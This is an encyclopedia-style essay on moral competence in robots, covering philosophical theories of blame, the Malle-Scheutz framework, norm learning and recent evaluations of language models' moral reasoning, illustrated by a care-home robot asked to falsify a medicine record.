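# Moral Competence in Robots and the Use of Blame-Laden Rebukes

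## What blame is, and why robots raise the question

Moral competence in robots is a set of capacities that includes having norms, judging and acting by them, and talking about them. It does not by itself imply free will or consciousness. The topic belongs to robot ethics and to human-robot interaction research, the study of how people and robots deal with one another. It concerns embodied machines that talk with people, for instance while helping to care for children or the elderly. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about whether a machine can have this competence, whether it can deserve blame for what it does, and whether it should blame people. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that a morally competent robot must be willing to object when a person proposes to break a shared norm, with a rebuke if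 necessary, even if doing so is impolite.

A norm is a standard that a community expects its members to keep, and a norm violation is an act, or a request for an act, that breaks one. A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and who can be answerable for them. Normal adults are the usual example. Very young children and animals are generally thought to lack the powers that responsibility requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

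Suppose that an aide in a care home has skipped the evening medicine round. She asks the home's robot, which keeps the medicine record, to enter the round as done. No resident has come to harm yet, but the night nurse will read the record and decide on doses from it. The skipped round is one norm violation and the request for a false entry is another. The robot has at least five replies open to it:

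- It can comply and make the entry.
- It can ask for clarification: "Do you mean the ground floor or both floors?"
- It can refuse: "I won't enter that."
- It can correct her: "The record is only for medicines that residents have actually taken."
- It can rebuke her: "You are asking me to falsify a record that keeps people safe. That is wrong, and you know it."

Of these replies, only the rebuke finds fault with the aide. The request for clarification treats the false entry as an acceptable task that is missing a detail. The refusal withholds the robot's help, but she could mistake it for a technical limit. The correction tells her what the norm is.

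### What blame adds to a refusal or a correction

In *A Theory of Blame*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) sort moral judgements by what they are about. Some set out or affirm a norm, as the robot's correction does. Others evaluate an event in the light of a norm, as in "that would be a false entry." Blame evaluates an agent for her part in the event. Ordinary speakers seem to distinguish these judgements. In one survey Malle and colleagues cite, fewer than 2% of lay definitions of blame referred to the wrongness of the behaviour. They also discuss an experiment by Cushman in which blame varied while ratings of wrongness stayed about the same. Participants read about a woman who tries to burn her lab partner's hand and fails. They blamed the woman less if her partner then burned herself on a different piece of metal than if nobody got hurt. Malle and colleagues explain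 this odd result by saying that participants were blaming the woman for a composite event, half of which she did not cause.

Blame also needs justification. People accept the claim that something is just wrong without an explanation, but they expect anyone who says that a person deserves blame to explain why. Malle and colleagues call this the demand for warrant. Meeting it requires facts about the person: whether she caused the event, whether she meant to, what her reasons were, and whether she could and should have prevented it.

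Suppose the aide in the care-home case sincerely believes that a colleague did the round. The entry would still be false, so the refusal and the correction would still be appropriate. But the rebuke would be a mistake, because it would assume she knows the entry is false. A robot that rebukes therefore needs to be right about what the aide knows as well as about the record.

*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes blame as harmful to the critic, the transgressor and the community, and explains the demand for evidence as a way of limiting that harm. In *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, Wen and Williams (2022) raise the same worry about robots, whose replies may damage rapport when they are too harsh or too mild for the violation.

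Malle and colleagues describe blame as both a private mental process that ends in a judgement and a public act of expressing that judgement. A rebuke is one such public act, and a blame-laden rebuke tells a person that he or she has done or asked for something wrong and is at fault for it. Zhu and colleagues do not formally define the phrase, but they contrast it with gentler replies that other researchers have given robots to say, such as "Whoa, man, that was inappropriate. Let's stay positive." That reply criticises a remark and then moves on, without quite blaming the speaker.

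A rebuke can also be calm. In a study by Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle, reported by Malle and colleagues, participants rated verbs of moral criticism. They judged blaming to be at least moderately thoughtful and fairly low in emotional intensity, close to rebuking, reproaching, accusing and scolding. They also rated it among the most socially acceptable forms of criticism, far more acceptable than attacking, slandering and vilifying.

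### What blame itself is

A person can blame someone silently, and a robot might utter a perfectly worded rebuke without blaming anyone. Whether the robot's rebuke would involve blame depends on what blame is, and philosophers have not agreed on this.

Saying that something is to blame can mean only that it caused harm, as when a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour or a cat for a broken vase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) treats this as causal responsibility and distinguishes it from interpersonal blame, which a person gives up when she forgives. Robots can plainly be to blame in the causal sense. In *Minimalist Blame* (2025), the philosopher Miranda Fricker is less sure that the two senses separate cleanly. People say that they blame the fence for getting in the way, and she thinks it strains plausibility to insist that none of this talk involves real blame.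 Anyone who reports that people "blame" a robot therefore has to find out whether they are blaming it as they would a person or only saying that it caused the harm.

On the simplest account of interpersonal blame, to blame the aide is to judge that she acted badly and that the act counts against her. Michael Zimmerman describes this as a debit in the wrongdoer's moral ledger. The judgement can be quite unemotional. J. J. C. Smart compared part of it to grading apples, though he added that blame, unlike grading, implies that the person is responsible. A machine might meet this standard. If the robot classes the request as a deliberate falsification and attributes it to the aide, it has something with the right content, provided that its internal states count as judgements.

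The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection that a person can make the judgement without blaming. A criminal may see that his partner's crime was wrong and still admire him for pulling it off. Gary Watson complained that the judgement account turns people who blame into "moral clerks" who record faults from a detached standpoint, a description that very nearly fits the robot in the care home.

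Watson's complaint suggests that blame involves emotion. Most modern discussion of the emotions involved begins with P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observes that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment, indignation and gratitude are what he calls reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show in what they do. In having these attitudes, we treat those people as participants in moral life and demand some degree of regard from them. R. Jay Wallace builds on this account and holds that blaming someone, as opposed to merely thinking blame appropriate, requires being emotionally exercised. On his view, a robot without feelings would not be blaming the aide, whatever words it produced.

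George Sher thinks the emotional account is too demanding, because we can blame Nero for burning Rome and feel nothing. If he is right, a robot's lack of feeling would not by itself disqualify it from blaming. Wallace replies that people who feel nothing about Nero judge him blameworthy but do not blame him. The dispute was about human beings and is unresolved, so we cannot simply draw a conclusion about machines from it.

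Strawson contrasts the reactive attitudes with what he calls the objective attitude, in which one sees a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained." He writes that one can talk and even negotiate with someone regarded this way, but only pretend to reason with them. An engineer ordinarily regards a faulty robot this way, but a robot could also treat a person this way. If it chose its wording only to make the aide behave, regardless of whether she had an answer, its rebuke would be a technique for managing her.

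A third group of philosophers understands blame in terms of what it communicates. Fricker's paradigm is what she calls Communicative Blame, which aims to bring the wrongdoer to a remorseful understanding of what she has done. In her example, from Jane Austen, Emma makes a cruel joke about the poor and ageing Miss Bates, and Mr Knightley tells her that it was badly done. When Emma tries to laugh it off, he grants part of her defence but persists until she sees what the joke meant to Miss Bates. Fricker insists that the blamer must be willing to concede points as well as persist, because someone who will accept only the response he had in mind is not aiming at a shared understanding.

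A robot could do part of this, since it can put the message into words the aide can understand. It would also have to take in her reply, such as that the pharmacy delivery never came, and revise its accusation if the reply is good.

The communicative account looks harder to satisfy when the robot is the one being blamed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson holds that a moral demand makes sense only on the assumption that its target can understand it. If the robot makes the false entry and the night nurse tells it off, the robot has to be able to understand what she means, and a change in its later behaviour might not be enough to show that it can. So a machine could conceivably deliver communicative blame without being a fit target for it. The account also has a general weakness, since a great deal of blame is never communicated to anyone.

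T. M. Scanlon's proposal doesn't fit neatly into any of these three groups. He holds that to blame someone is to judge that she has impaired her relationship with others and to revise one's own attitudes and intentions towards her accordingly. A robot that began requiring a second signature on the aide's entries would have revised something, at least outwardly. Wallace objected that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame". Readers who think the second signature is a poor substitute for indignation will probably agree.

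Fricker suspects that no strict definition will cover everything people now call blame, and that most of the rival accounts each describe some real form of it. If she is right, the question of whether a robot can blame has no single answer and has to be asked separately about judging, resenting and addressing a demand.

### Three questions that run together

Discussions of robots and blame often mix three questions: whether a robot can deserve blame, whether people do or should blame it, and whether it should blame people.

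The question of desert is whether the robot itself is blameworthy, meaning that it deserves blame. Suppose it makes the false entry and a resident misses a dose. The robot may have helped cause the harm, and everybody may be angry with it, but neither is enough to make it blameworthy. The theory of responsibility deals with what a machine would need to deserve blame, which might be control over its acts, an understanding of norms or something further.

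Whether people blame robots is a question for experiments. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests (2020)* cites research in which people morally judged and blamed robots much as they would other people, and argues that talking robots can influence human morality whatever their actual status as agents. The resident's family may therefore blame the robot and be wrong to do so. Or they may have good reason to blame it even though it doesn't deserve blame. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where a reward or punishment will be effective. By that test, a robot that changes its behavior after a scolding is a suitable target for blame. Wallace objects that this view overlooks the individual who did wrong. It also seems to permit blaming the innocent whenever that is useful.

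Whether a robot should blame people depends partly on consequences, such as how a rebuke affects the aide and another aide who overhears it, and partly on standing, the entitlement to blame someone, which a critic can lack even when the criticism is true. Whether the robot can itself deserve blame doesn't settle the question, since its rebuke might do good even if it can't, and it might lack standing even if it can. Zhu and colleagues, however, connect the two questions by proposing the ability to rebuke as one criterion for assessing artificial moral agency, which is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

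Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility, which Levy summarizes in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. Someone is responsible for an act in the sense of attributability if it expresses who she is and what she cares about. She is responsible in the sense of accountability if others may fairly demand an answer from her or impose a sanction. Watson thought that someone could be responsible in the first sense without being fully responsible in the second. For example, a cruel act may fully express who a man is, yet his upbringing may have made it so hard for him to learn respect for others that holding him fully accountable would be unfair.

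The gap between attributability and accountability could be wider with a robot. If the care-home robot reliably put obedience to staff ahead of the truth of the record, across many requests and however people worded them, someone might say that the false entry expressed the robot's priorities and so was attributable to it, provided that such a stable ordering amounts to caring about anything. It would still be unclear what it would mean for the family to demand an answer from the robot, or what would count as a sanction. Some philosophers, including Scanlon and Angela Smith, deny that there is such a gap. They hold that once an act is attributable to an agent in the relevant way, nothing more is needed to hold the agent accountable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For them, whether a robot could deserve blame would depend entirely on whether its priorities are really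 its own evaluations or only its designers' instructions carried out.

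## What moral competence would require of a robot

Bertram Malle, the psychologist who co-wrote *A Theory of Blame*, and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz have proposed an account of moral competence in robots. They start from what ordinary people expect of one another and ask which of these capacities a machine could have. They do not claim to define "true" moral competence.

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) listed four components: a system of norms and the language for communicating about them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they made the language a fifth component, moral vocabulary. Separating norms from vocabulary is useful for thinking about machines, because a machine can have one without the other. For example,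 a scheduling program can enforce a rule it has no words for, and a chatbot can talk fluently about duty without fulfilling any duties. In *Learning How to Behave* (2019), they kept the five components but grouped norms and vocabulary as constituents, and judgement, action and communication as activities that draw on them.

### The five elements in the care home

To handle the aide's request to enter a skipped medicine round as done, the care-home robot first needs a system of norms. Malle and Scheutz describe norms as arranged in levels, from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) to values such as respect. The robot would need the rule that staff record only the doses residents have taken, and would need to connect that rule with residents' safety. It presumably also has a norm of doing what staff ask, and it has to work out that the recording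 rule overrides that norm here. In 2015 Malle and Scheutz thought such flexibility was within reach of AI if designers kept to a manageable set of contexts, such as those involved in caring for the elderly at home.

A moral vocabulary includes words for norms, the qualities of people, violations and violators, and responses to violations, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. A robot whose only term was "invalid entry" could refuse the aide, but it could not tell her that she had asked for something dishonest or recognise her apology as an apology.

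Moral cognition begins with detecting a violation in a stream of events. Deciding whether to blame the person requires further facts about her, and small details can reverse the judgement. Malle and Scheutz give the example "Sharon took a t-shirt out of the store without paying." About 75% of people judge that she did so intentionally. If the next sentence explains that she was homeless and needed a shirt, people no longer doubt that it was intentional. If it explains that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, they judge that it was unintentional. The aide's explanation for skipping the round could change the judgement in the same way.

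Malle and Scheutz doubt that the robot needs feelings for any of this, since they find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotion. But they note that people expect a critic to sound concerned, and that a flat statement that a man deserves "a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child could upset whoever hears it. So the robot may need to scale the intensity of its wording even if it has nothing corresponding to anger.

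Decision and action form a separate element because an agent can detect violations and still commit them. Young children notice violations of many rules that they can't yet take into account in their own plans. The care-home robot might classify the entry as false and still make it because a staff member asked. To meet this requirement, it has to represent its options, look for relevant information (such as any sign that the round took place), weigh what it finds and choose a course of action that it can still revise. Malle and Scheutz say that it does not need metaphysical free will, because most people seem to use the term "free will" to mean only the capacity to choose and act without much obstruction. However, they think it must be able to learn from blame, since blame cannot regulate the behaviour of something that never adjusts.

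Moral communication lets the robot express its judgements and account for its own conduct. If it made the false entry on purpose, it owes the night nurse a reason that might justify doing so. If it misheard a room number, it owes her an explanation of what caused the error and what it could have done to prevent it. Malle and Scheutz add that people will see robots as low in status, so a robot may sometimes have to hold back criticism unless safety is at stake, as it is in the care home.

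They insist that having these capacities is different from being a moral agent, a notion they think bundles together too many things. They also allow for partial competence, so a robot might judge well but decide badly. They predict that people who perceive a robot to have a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements will treat it as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and as a target of blame.

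That standard is easy to meet, and it concerns how the robot appears. A robot that speaks well about right and wrong might meet it on norms and vocabulary alone, regardless of what it then does to the medicine record. The prediction is also hard to test as stated. Malle and Scheutz observe that a robot shows its norms most convincingly by exercising one of the other elements, so an experimenter would struggle to vary the first condition without also changing the second.

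### Norms and their contexts

Everything in this account depends on the system of norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not to do something in a certain context, which enough members of the community follow and demand that one another follow. This demand distinguishes norms from popular habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do, but they do insist that others wait in line to order. The definition does not require punishment, because a community might follow some norm so well that nobody ever has to enforce it.

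On this view, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that both conditions hold and follows the instruction because of them. So a robot that never falsifies the record because its software has no edit function isn't complying with a norm.

Malle and colleagues write a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context and 𝔻 takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). The value expresses how strongly the community demands the action. One proposal they cite treats the share of people who comply as a measure of confidence, which sets the width of an interval around that value. Entering a dose that nobody took would have a value near 0 in the live medicine record. In a practice copy used for training, entering the same dose might be optional, or prescribed if the trainer has asked for it.

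Malle and colleagues summarise early research suggesting that context matters this much in ordinary life too. When people were asked what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. The figure may be somewhat inflated, since people can describe one general norm in different words for different places. Even so, it suggests why Malle and Scheutz call it impossible to write the norms down in advance. A robot given a full list would still have to recognise which context it was in, using cues such as the room, the time of day, and who is present and in what role. Checking every planned action against every norm could also overwhelm the robot's computing power. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest confining it to one domain, such as a nursing home, and having it ask a question when a request matches none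 of its duties there.

Some of these difficulties came from the limits of the technology at the time. In 2019 Malle and colleagues judged that artificial agents could not recognise who is doing what to whom, and in what role. Their points about learning depend less on the state of the technology. People who respect a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer can see. A robot that watched honest staff for a year would see thousands of true entries and no evidence that false ones are forbidden. It would learn of the prohibition when somebody broke it, possibly causing harm, and somebody else objected. Such objections are rarest in the well-run homes where one would most want to train the robot.

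Observation also fails to separate norms from desires. At the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from how they act, can learn both patterns without distinguishing them. A system that has learned only which action scores best also has no representation of the norm, so it cannot state the norm or detect a conflict between two norms. Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which designers build in a starting set of norms and the robot revises it through instruction, observation and feedback. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) sets out such a procedure, in which community members repeatedly judge how well the robot complies.

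The hybrid has another advantage, which follows from the definition of a norm. Suppose that the staff of a badly run home routinely fill in the record from memory at the end of the shift, and no longer expect better of one another. Accurate recording then meets neither condition for being a norm in that home. A robot that had learned only from its colleagues would be competent by local standards but dangerous to the residents. Built-in norms could prevent this, but somebody has to choose them, and a designer can't determine which demands are right from a description of what communities demand.

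Robots have made limited progress toward meeting these requirements. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) judges that artificial agents, including robots that deliver medications, still "fundamentally lack social and moral competence."

### Is competence more than a list?

Someone could object that a robot with all five elements might still not be morally competent, because the elements might not work together. The care-home robot could hold the right norm, call falsification wrong, recognise the aide's request as falsification, make sensible decisions elsewhere, and still enter the dose. It would have each element to some degree, but its judgement that the entry is wrong would not stop it from making the entry.

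Language models give this objection some force. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and they conclude from earlier studies that language models are far better at understanding moral reasons than at acting on them.

The account partly answers this objection. Malle and Scheutz treat norms as a prerequisite for the other elements, and Malle and colleagues count an act as compliance only if the agent does it because of the norm. Together, these claims require a single set of norms to govern what the robot notices, does and says. If they made this requirement explicit, the objection would be much weaker. The framework as it stands lets a designer satisfy the elements one at a time, and its allowance for partial competence makes this easy.

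A second objection is that a robot could pass every behavioural test without understanding anything. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would credit it with mathematical competence. Julia Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, call the moral version of this the facsimile problem. The worry, as Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) explain in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

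Malle and Scheutz reply to a related objection, that a moral robot would have to feel other people's pain. They point out that feeling someone's pain and then acting badly earns no credit, and that few people would deny moral action to an agent that reliably reduced pain by some other means. If a robot's conduct clearly shows that it cares, they say, the conduct will matter more than the internal structure that produces it. This is plausible as a claim about what people will accept, but it doesn't settle whether the robot understands, because people can accept an imitation.

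Testing could partly settle the disagreement, though. A facsimile should fail on cases unlike the ones it copied, so a robot is less likely to be one if it gives the right reply however the aide words her request, and changes that reply when a relevant fact changes. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes a strong sense of moral competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. No score on a reasoning test would be enough to establish moral competence in that sense.

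### Whether anyone should build it

When Stacey (2014) interviewed Malle about a US Navy grant for work on moral robots, Malle said that if robots deal with people and make more and more decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical." In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) examine the usual reasons of this kind, including that moral machines would prevent harm, earn public trust and reason better than people do, and argue that none of them justifies the project. Preventing harm, for instance, is a matter of safety, and engineers make machines safe without giving them moral reasoning. They want the builders to bear the burden of proof, and commercial development to stop until the builders have met it.

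In *Can We Program or Train Robots to Be Good?*, Amanda Sharkey (2020) reviews robots that their makers describe as ethical and finds that they work only in narrow, constrained settings. Much of what is called ethics in these robots is closer to safety. She sees some value in continuing the research, but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

The care home example shows how strong this position is. The managers could set the record to accept a dose only after someone scans the resident's wristband and the packet. This would prevent the aide from getting a false entry, however often she asked, without any machine having to evaluate her conduct.

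In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argue against van Wynsberghe and Robbins that there are good reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly, and that the useful question is which machines to develop, for which purposes and in which settings. A scanner can block only the violations its designers foresaw. A robot that holds conversations will also encounter violations they did not foresee, such as a request to tell the night nurse that the aide stayed until nine when she left at seven. The robot has to respond even though no setting on the medicine record covers that request.

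But this reply assumes that the talking robot is already in the home, and Sharkey would question putting it there. The reply also supports only some of the elements on the list. The need to prevent harm is a reason for the robot to recognise and refuse a bad request, but a separate argument is needed for telling the aide that she is at fault.

### How researchers test language models

Language models increasingly supply robots' speech, and with it much of their moral vocabulary and judgement. Researchers have tested these models far more than they have tested robots, but for a long time they mainly tested the models' verdicts on cases. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations from 2020 to mid-2025, and all but one asked for such verdicts. Only 33 also asked for a justification, and 3 examined whether a model could tell when it needed more information, as the care-home robot must before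 it accuses anyone. Three quarters of the papers marked verdicts against a reference answer, usually people's judgement, so a model could get full marks for bad reasons or none.

Kilov and colleagues scored the reasoning instead. They asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and name any missing information. In the first experiment, 590 raters compared pairs of answers to 12 published vignettes. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features. Raters would prefer the answer of the best of these, GPT-4o, to the human one about 58% of the time (an advantage of 0.33 in log-odds).

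For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases, removed the morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. With 586 raters, three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, at −0.35, or a preference rate of about 41%. Published vignettes evidently make the task easier for models, since a word like "steal" already identifies the problem. The method is still current, though the ranking is out of date because the models are from early 2025. We should be cautious about the raters, however, because professional philosophers in this experiment did no better than lay people on any task. This could mean either that philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases or that lay raters can't see where it does.

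For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion names something that good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, with a weight from −3 to +3. A language model then checked other models' reasoning against the criteria for half of the dilemmas. Across 14 models, the reasoning met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These are averages of each model's published scores, and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures.) The scores had almost no relation to the models' results in mathematics or programming.

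The low scores are less damning when compared with people's. To check the criteria, Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately good reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the cases, and it averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. The comparison is rough because the models often wrote more, but a score of about half evidently isn't a sign of incompetence.

Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test was at fault. They gave models the same task as the experts, which was to write criteria for a case. The lists by three leading models of the time covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had listed, while the same models' essays had scored about 70. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were narrower than the instructions allowed. After two language models rewrote those criteria in more general terms, the average score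 of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that the models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they reason well, because the revised test barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, scored 89.0 on the rewritten criteria, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude from such scores that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but the scores could equally be high because the rewritten criteria are easy to satisfy. They accept that their results don't show whether the models make their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

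### Right answers and right reasons

Scoring a written justification separates a right answer from a well-argued one, but it doesn't show that the argument produced the answer. A model might list every consideration against falsifying a medicine record and still make the false entry because of how the request was worded.

Libert and colleagues examine what changes models' decisions and ignore what the models say. They put nine leading models of 2026 in charge of three simulated workplaces. In one, the model monitors a factory with a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to intervene although its instructions require a manager's approval. The researchers count neither choice as correct. They reworded each scenario in five ways without changing any relevant fact, and raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran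 each combination 100 times. In further versions, they added facts that made one option better for everyone and explicitly permitted.

A model with a coherent policy should make the same decision however the situation is worded. It may change its decision once as the stakes rise, but it should not switch back and forth. It should not choose at random, and it should take the option that everyone prefers when there is one. None of the nine models met all of these requirements across the three workplaces, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model made a given decision by 99 percentage points.

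That figure is a maximum, and the study includes no human comparison, so we don't know how consistent people would be under the same conditions. Libert and colleagues suggest that these agents cannot yet be meaningfully aligned with human values, but three scenarios are too few to support that claim. The result still bears directly on the facsimile problem. If an irrelevant change of wording reverses a decision, the relevant facts did not determine it, however good the accompanying explanation.

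Steadiness rules out some bad reasons without identifying good ones. A robot that made every false entry anyone asked for would be stable and decisive, and would fail only in cases where everybody agreed that it should refuse. A researcher could get closer to identifying good reasons by combining the two kinds of test in a way that none of these evaluations quite does. For the care-home robot, this would mean rewording the aide's request many times, then changing one fact that matters, such as whether the round took place, and checking whether the robot's reply and its stated reason change together.

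Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only 5 used anything besides text, and by their assessment only one required the model to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. Zhu and Lazar cite *EgoNormia*, a test by Rezaei and colleagues (2025) in which models had to work out the norms of a situation from first-person video. The best models that could process images did far worse than people. A robot in a care home has to detect from similar input that the round was skipped, without a written description.

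## Whether a machine can deserve blame

If the care-home robot's false entry costs a resident her dose, her family may well be furious with it. Philosophers who say that it doesn't deserve their anger mostly argue in the same pattern:

1. Nothing is blameworthy unless it has a certain capacity.
2. Machines lack that capacity.
3. So no machine is blameworthy.

Philosophers differ on which capacity a machine would need to deserve blame. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) sort the proposed capacities into six groups: intentionality (having beliefs, desires and intentions), rationality and action, sentience, autonomy, normative understanding, and sociality and personhood. They also note that whichever capacity a philosopher picks, roboticists usually reply that they can engineer it into the next generation of robots. A sceptic must therefore name a capacity that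 engineers could never supply, or conclude only that current machines cannot deserve blame.

The conclusion that a machine cannot deserve blame can also mean several things. It might be absurd to punish a robot but still fair to judge it negatively, so we have to ask which kind of blameworthiness each version of the conclusion rules out.

### Feeling and suffering

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that deserving blame requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity, respects rights, and insults and betrays people, all without sympathy or guilt. Suppose the zombie is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she says her foot hurts. Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving,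 since it has never felt any. She thinks robots are in much the same position. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction and does not know what aching arms feel like.

She argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Such a being has neither good will nor ill will, so it is not an appropriate target of praise or blame. She takes from Hume the idea that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally.

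Himma reaches a similar requirement in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, where he says that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. Hakli and Mäkelä report Robert Sparrow's argument that we can hold someone responsible only if it is at least conceivable to reward or punish them, which is hard to make sense of for a robot that cannot suffer.

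Himma and Sparrow may well be right that locking the robot in a cupboard would punish nobody. But people also blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could answer that the dead were able to feel it when they acted. Even so, a robot's inability to suffer a sanction bears on whether the sanction makes sense, and only indirectly on whether the false entry was the robot's fault. Véliz's argument is a more serious challenge because it concerns the act itself.

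Semler (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (what an experience feels like) from access consciousness (having information available for memory and reasoning). She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but argues that four capacities moral agency requires (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) can each exist without phenomenal consciousness.

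Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. We use a third-person concept of pain whenever we think about somebody else's pain. A being with only that concept could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the being to know its obligations. She also doesn't accept that only feelings can move an agent to act well. Most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure, and a being without feelings could still want others to be well off.

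Véliz requires agents to have felt some pain, but not every kind. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by drawing on other experiences of pain. Semler doubts that such experience helps much. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and we know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we cannot imagine what it feels.

However, everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler admits this, and says her claim is partly speculative because no being yet has moral understanding without consciousness. The octopus example may even support Véliz's view. We think hurting an octopus is wrong because we suppose it feels pain, and we arguably know what is bad about pain from our own experience.

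A critic can also reject Semler's list of capacities as incomplete. Madva (2019) argues, against Neil Levy, that on a Strawsonian view a responsible agent must be capable of reactive attitudes such as resentment, and that these attitudes partly consist of felt experiences. If so, a robot that cannot feel guilt or resentment is not a responsible agent, however well it reasons. Semler concedes that her argument will not persuade people who hold emotion-centred theories of responsibility. The dispute over consciousness therefore depends largely on an older dispute about what responsibility is, which engineering cannot resolve.

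### Understanding the wrong

A sceptic can drop the demand for feeling and require only that the machine understand why its act is wrong. Himma sets two conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He breaks this knowledge down into having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. He thinks all this presupposes consciousness, but he defines none of these abilities in terms of feeling, and researchers can test a machine for each of them.

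Semler also requires understanding. She imagines a person who identifies moral reasons, weighs them and acts accordingly, perhaps by consulting a moral rulebook, without understanding any of it. She uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account to describe what this person lacks. On that account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the explanation to the verdict and back, and do the same in similar cases. The care-home robot would have to explain why a false entry is wrong, then work out whether the same explanation applies when the aide asks it to record a real dose as given earlier than it was. In Semler's view, none of these abilities requires feeling.

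Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, because he thinks we grasp the meaning of "morally wrong" partly through moral emotions. He compares an agent without these emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but not those that depend on how colours look, such as the connection between blue and calm. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people and even why.

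Both sides appeal to psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments intelligently but lack guilt and remorse. Véliz takes them to show that intelligence alone doesn't bring an appreciation of morality. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous, which suggests that dulled feeling contributes to the problem. Semler thinks that psychopaths may fully understand morality but not care about it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents, or that they may be poor at governing their own conduct. The evidence is compatible with either reading, and since psychopaths do feel pain, they are an imperfect guide to machines that feel nothing.

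Véliz also argues that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A robot programmed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but other cases would need exceptions that nobody had thought of. This is a good argument against a machine that runs on fixed rules, but a weaker one against a machine that deliberates. Semler sees no reason why an agent without consciousness would have to follow fixed rules.

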